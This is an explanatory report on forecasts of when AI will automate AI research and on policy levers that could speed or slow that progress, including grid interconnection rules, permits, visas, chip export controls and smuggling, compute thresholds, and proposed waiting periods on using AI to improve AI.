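The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, builds a detailed model of AI research. Its latest forecast dates are in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update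 Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
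| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

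The dates are not directly comparable because the milestones differ, and some of the gap also comes from different assumptions. The panel's dates assume only that the milestone arrives this century. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it, so they leave out the "not for sale" constraints that depend on permission.

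The project does model other limits. Its forecasts include trends in compute and research staff, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected both to grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI. In August the group also began to simulate the training run of the leading model, because a better algorithm helps only after someone trains a model with it. This somewhat slowed its forecast of the later stages. The model treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modeling data separately would lengthen the timeline a bit. The model also ignores the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production, which could shorten the timeline.

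The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The November update, which predicts that AI will surpass human researchers in 2027, is based mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with about 80% of the gain due to AI, which implies a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the most aggressive version of the project's August model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4%.

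Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and keeping only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure gave a median of February 2027. All of this depends on one company's data. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR called its 80% estimate a very uncertain guess.

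If the 2027 date is right, most physical constraints can't affect it, because nearly all the chip factories and power plants that will matter by then are already running or under construction. The likely obstacles are a shortage of compute for experiments, weak research judgment and a deliberate pause. METR's November results on judgment count against the early date, since the choice of research questions is hard to check.

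The same objection applies to Patel's forecast. Patel's view changed in large part because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check many answers. The forecast therefore assumes that AI research, and then every other field, is similar enough to mathematics for the same methods to work.

Erdil has argued since 2025 that research needs compute and real-world data as well as thinking, so a surge in AI labor alone would not automate the economy. On that view, physical limits matter a great deal. A timeline that ends in 2040 includes years after the leaders have used up their room to grow, and probably enough time to build several generations of chip factories. The panel's dates, around 2050, leave even more time for supply to expand, so a shortage of memory or turbines before 2030 can hardly explain them. The panel's members answered in April and May, before METR's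 reports on Anthropic and on longer tasks, and some may now expect earlier dates.

### Common errors

Adding together delays that overlap makes a forecast too long. Suppose a data center needs one year for permits, then two years for construction, and a turbine that takes three years to arrive. A developer who orders the turbine on the first day can open after three years, not six, because the turbine can be on order during permitting and construction. It is the same mistake to add a two-year delay for chips to a two-year delay for power. If a power shortage would have kept the chips idle anyway, their late arrival adds no further delay.

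**Treating flat spending as flat compute.** Suppose the world's stock of compute triples in a year, from 1 unit to 3, and spending then stays the same. Chips bought each year still add to the stock, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before:

| | Added | Stock | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Year 2 | 3 | 6 | 2-fold |
| Year 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.75-fold |
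| Year 4 | 6.75 | 17.25 | 1.64-fold |

The example ignores chips wearing out, which would lower the later figures. Even if spending stays flat for three years, compute still grows nearly sixfold. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own forecast, and sees no reason to expect progress to stop in 2029 even if the leaders' compute growth slows.

Halving the growth rate in the formulas above means halving the number of doublings per year. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so half that rate is one doubling, or twofold growth. Halving the percentage increase instead, from 300% to 150%, gives 2.5-fold growth, which is still about two-thirds as fast as fourfold.

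Horizons have grown faster lately partly because AI already helps with research. A forecaster who extends the recent trend and then multiplies it by a speed-up from AI counts that help twice. Until August, the AI Futures Project made a related error in its model by treating today's pace as what people would achieve without AI, which made its forecasts too early. It corrected this once AI's contribution had grown too large to ignore.

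## Where governments can speed up or slow down AI progress

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that no government will slow AI down. Governments already affect its pace in both directions, because they decide who may connect to the grid, which factories get subsidies, who may work in the country and where companies may sell chips. They have the most influence over an input that meets four conditions:

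- It is scarce now, so a change in supply changes the pace of progress.
- Few firms supply it, so officials can deal with all of them.
- Officials can see and count it.
- Buyers can't get around a rule by paying more.

| Input | Scarce now | Few suppliers | Easy to count | Hard to buy around | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | Yes | Yes, one | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes, three | Partly | Yes | 3.5 |
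| Grid connections | Yes | Yes, usually one utility per area | Yes | Partly, with on-site power | 3.5 |
| Permission to build | In some places | Yes, the government itself | Yes | Partly, by moving | 3 |
| Developers' research compute | Yes | Yes, a few developers | Only from inside the company | Partly | 3 |
| Finished AI chips | For some buyers | Yes | Partly | Partly, by smuggling or renting abroad | 2.5 |
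| Skilled construction workers | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | 1.5 |
| Experienced researchers | Yes | No | Partly | No | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic ideas | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Training data | In some fields | No | No | No | 0.5 |

A "yes" scores 1 and a partial yes 0.5. The scores are rough judgments. A government also needs authority over the supplier, but ASML is Dutch and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. The US government influences such companies through diplomacy and through a rule that extends American export controls to some foreign products made with American technology.

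### Connecting large users to the grid

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates long-distance power lines, to write national rules for connecting large electricity users. FERC decided ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Instead, on June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules or change them within 60 days.

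The orders changed no rules, as Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out. According to Bracewell (2026), they also left out areas without a regional operator, including much of the Southeast and West. Texas runs its own grid, mostly outside FERC's authority. But analysts cited in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) think the approach protects FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the limits of its authority.

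FERC later extended the deadline, and all six operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). FERC normally has 60 days to answer such filings, so the first decisions could come in January. Approval isn't certain, since in October FERC rejected most of an earlier plan from PJM, the largest operator, because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

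PJM now proposes to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Gayed estimates that this is about half the current time, which would save roughly a year. A data center would open about a year sooner if its utility orders transformers only after the study. It would open no sooner if it also had to wait for a gas turbine that was due later anyway.

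Customers who take PJM's faster services would have to cut their power use within five minutes when asked. One failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. Four other operators would cut off interruptible customers automatically once the power price reached a set level:

| Operator | Price that triggers a cut, per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| SPP (central states) | $25 |
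| MISO (mainly the Midwest) | $100 |
| NYISO (New York) | $200 |
| ISO-NE (New England) | $250 |

An idle 1 GW data center wastes about $900 in chip and building costs for every megawatt-hour it doesn't use ($7.9 billion a year ÷ 8.76 million megawatt-hours). Its owner would pay far more than these prices to stay connected, but the rules would not allow it, because they protect other customers from being outbid. A data center could avoid the cuts only with its own generators or batteries.

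MISO also proposes a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000. That is trivial for a $38 billion site but might deter a developer from filing the same project in several places.

Reforms to how power plants connect to the grid are further along. In November FERC approved a MISO plan to speed up studies of about 125 GW of generation and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). In June the trade group Advanced Energy United praised grid operators' progress on reform but found no evidence yet that they were processing connection requests any faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

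### Permits, factories and visas

If agencies met the two-year legal limit for a full federal environmental review, they would save about two and a half years compared with the average before 2018. But most data centers on private land don't need one. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would give opponents 150 days to sue over such reviews instead of six years. It wouldn't have saved the Digital Gateway project in Virginia, because the plaintiffs there relied on state and county rules about public notice, and only states can fix that kind of delay.

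Changes to air permitting would shorten projects by less, but they would apply more often. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would let developers start building the non-polluting parts of a plant before they receive an air permit. The developer of a large on-site power plant could then do up to a year of construction while waiting for the permit.

Subsidies do little to make chip factories faster to build. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for American factories and a tax credit worth 25% of their cost. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 for factories that start construction by the end of 2026. TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years to go from its announcement in May 2020 to volume production in late 2024. SK Hynix's Indiana plant is on a similar schedule.

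A subsidy makes a company more willing to build a fab. With the 35% credit, a $20 billion fab costs its owner $13 billion, so the owner loses less if the shortage ends before the fab opens. But companies would otherwise have built some of these fabs in Taiwan or South Korea, and advanced fabs compete for ASML's machines wherever they are.

The main delay in hiring foreign researchers in the United States is the annual lottery for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Companies entered about 344,000 eligible registrations for fiscal year 2026, and the government selected about 120,000. A candidate who isn't selected usually has to wait a year. In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for 12 months, on new applications for workers outside the country.

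The visa fee is about 0.1% of the yearly pay of a researcher on a $300 million four-year package. Such researchers can often get an O-1 visa instead, which is for people with extraordinary ability and has no cap. The fee is a much greater burden for universities and small companies, where many future research leaders start. A visa mostly moves a researcher from one country to another. It adds to the world's supply of experienced researchers only if the move lets the researcher work on large training runs.

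| Measure | Wait it shortens | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's one-year review | Grid study | About a year |
| Interruptible power | Network upgrades | Possibly years, in return for power cuts |
| Deadlines for federal reviews | Environmental review | About 2.5 years at the few sites that need a full one |
| Building before the air permit | Air permit | Up to a year |
| Chip factory subsidies | The owner's decision to build | Unknown, and little or none of the construction time |
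| More visas | The annual draw | A year for each draw a candidate would have lost |

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, and sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China.

American export controls have clearly limited China's supply of AI chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. At roughly 0.8 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 480,000 H100s, about a third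 of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

Smuggling reduces the effect of American export controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

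Export controls on chipmaking tools leak less than controls on chips. A chip fits in a suitcase, but an EUV lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. The risk is that China learns to build its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype EUV machine and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

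American policy has also changed direction. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, then issued a stricter order late in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to pass three bills. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools.

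Even complete control of hardware would not stop foreign developers from improving their models by buying expert data in the United States or training on the answers of American models.

### Compute thresholds

Some laws set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California includes reinforcement learning in that count. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. One frontier developer proposed in June that Congress write the state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

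A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations. A threshold at that level would miss those models, including some that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reports. California's law would still cover Anthropic as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above it.

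A lower threshold could cover many more developers, most of which pose little risk. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need about 5 × 10²³ in late 2026. At October's average H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, and a third of peak speed, that much computation costs about $1 million, which hundreds of companies and universities could afford.

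Lower compute needs also make a secret project easier to hide. backslashN calls the Anthropic disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 with the newest methods would still take about 10²⁶ operations, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more. About 40,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and that is less than a third of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024. But smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, and final training runs use only a small part of a developer's research compute.

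OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error described earlier. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Pachocki also acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could get around the limit by building a very capable model that is bad at predicting some irrelevant part of the text.

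### Slowing the use of AI to build AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer that trains a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

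Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Two groups estimated the effect with models from the AI Futures Project, so their results are not independent. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers when AI could do all AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a fourth measure, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable.

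| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to later milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | – |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | 4 weeks (white-collar work); 37 days (superintelligence) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months (white-collar work); 126 days for a 60-day wait (superintelligence) |
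| 15% cap on capabilities research | – | About a year (intelligence explosion) |

The waiting period has a modest effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 60 days behind the newest has a horizon about two-thirds as long, and one 90 days behind has a horizon more than half as long.

The cap's estimate can be checked roughly using Larsen and Dean's example, in which a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% is about a 4.3-fold reduction. Because the leaders' compute grows about fourfold a year, the cut would take the company back to roughly the research compute it had a year earlier. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or run safety research, so it would lose less money than it would from a pause. Auditors would have to check how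 it used its chips and often judge whether an experiment was safety research or capabilities research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three figures that developers should report.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed much stricter limits in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize AI systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

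### Objections from both sides

Some opponents of new rules call them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had described Amodei's November plan that way. The worry is reasonable, because mandatory testing and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic.

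Parts of the plan don't fit that explanation, though. A waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, since a follower's model may not be strong enough to trigger it. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and says complying with the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests investors didn't expect the plan to cost the company much. They may have expected it to help Anthropic or to barely slow it, and share prices also move for other reasons.

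Supporters of faster building argue that delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Energy Secretary Chris Wright makes an economic case for building faster, and the Department of Energy (2026) presents faster grid connections as important to both national security and prosperity.

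Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day commitment to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog beside the Grand Canyon. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic rules alone can't provide enough time.

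The sides disagree mainly about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe and how quickly China would catch up, neither of which anyone can measure well. If making it safe takes only a few extra months, a waiting period may be worthwhile. If it takes many years, only an agreement between the United States and China could provide that much time.

### The United States and China

The two countries are short of different things:

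| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | First access to most of the world's supply | Limited by export controls and by a lack of EUV machines |
| Electricity | About 15 GW of dependable new capacity a year | About 430 GW of new plants of all kinds in 2024, over 50 GW of it burning coal or gas |
| Permission to build | Local votes and lawsuits can stop a site | Residents can't vote out the officials who approve a site |
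| Most useful measure to speed up | Faster grid connections and permits | Domestic memory and chipmaking tools |
| Easiest way for an outsider to slow it | Few, since most suppliers are American or allied | Controls on chips, memory and tools |

An extra gigawatt of power helps an American developer that already has chips waiting much more than a Chinese developer, who may have power but no advanced chips to use it. China's shortage is also harder to fix with money, because China would have to reproduce the EUV machines that only one company makes. American power shortages can ease within a few years if manufacturers and regulators act, and China's chip shortage may ease over time if its EUV project succeeds.

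This is also why the same measure can speed up AI progress in one country and slow it in another. When the late-2026 export order kept chips from foreign customers, more chips became available in the United States, and some rental prices there fell.

Grid rules can speed up or slow down AI progress within one country. An operator that can cut a data center's power within five minutes can connect it sooner, because the site then doesn't add to peak demand. The US government could cut power the same way to slow AI training, if Congress gave it the authority. Applications for large grid connections also show where big data centers are. A secret cluster of 40,000 H100s would need about 68 MW, enough to require a large connection or a visible power plant of its own. Inspectors enforcing a slowdown agreement could start with the list of applications, and a company looking for spare power could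 use it too.
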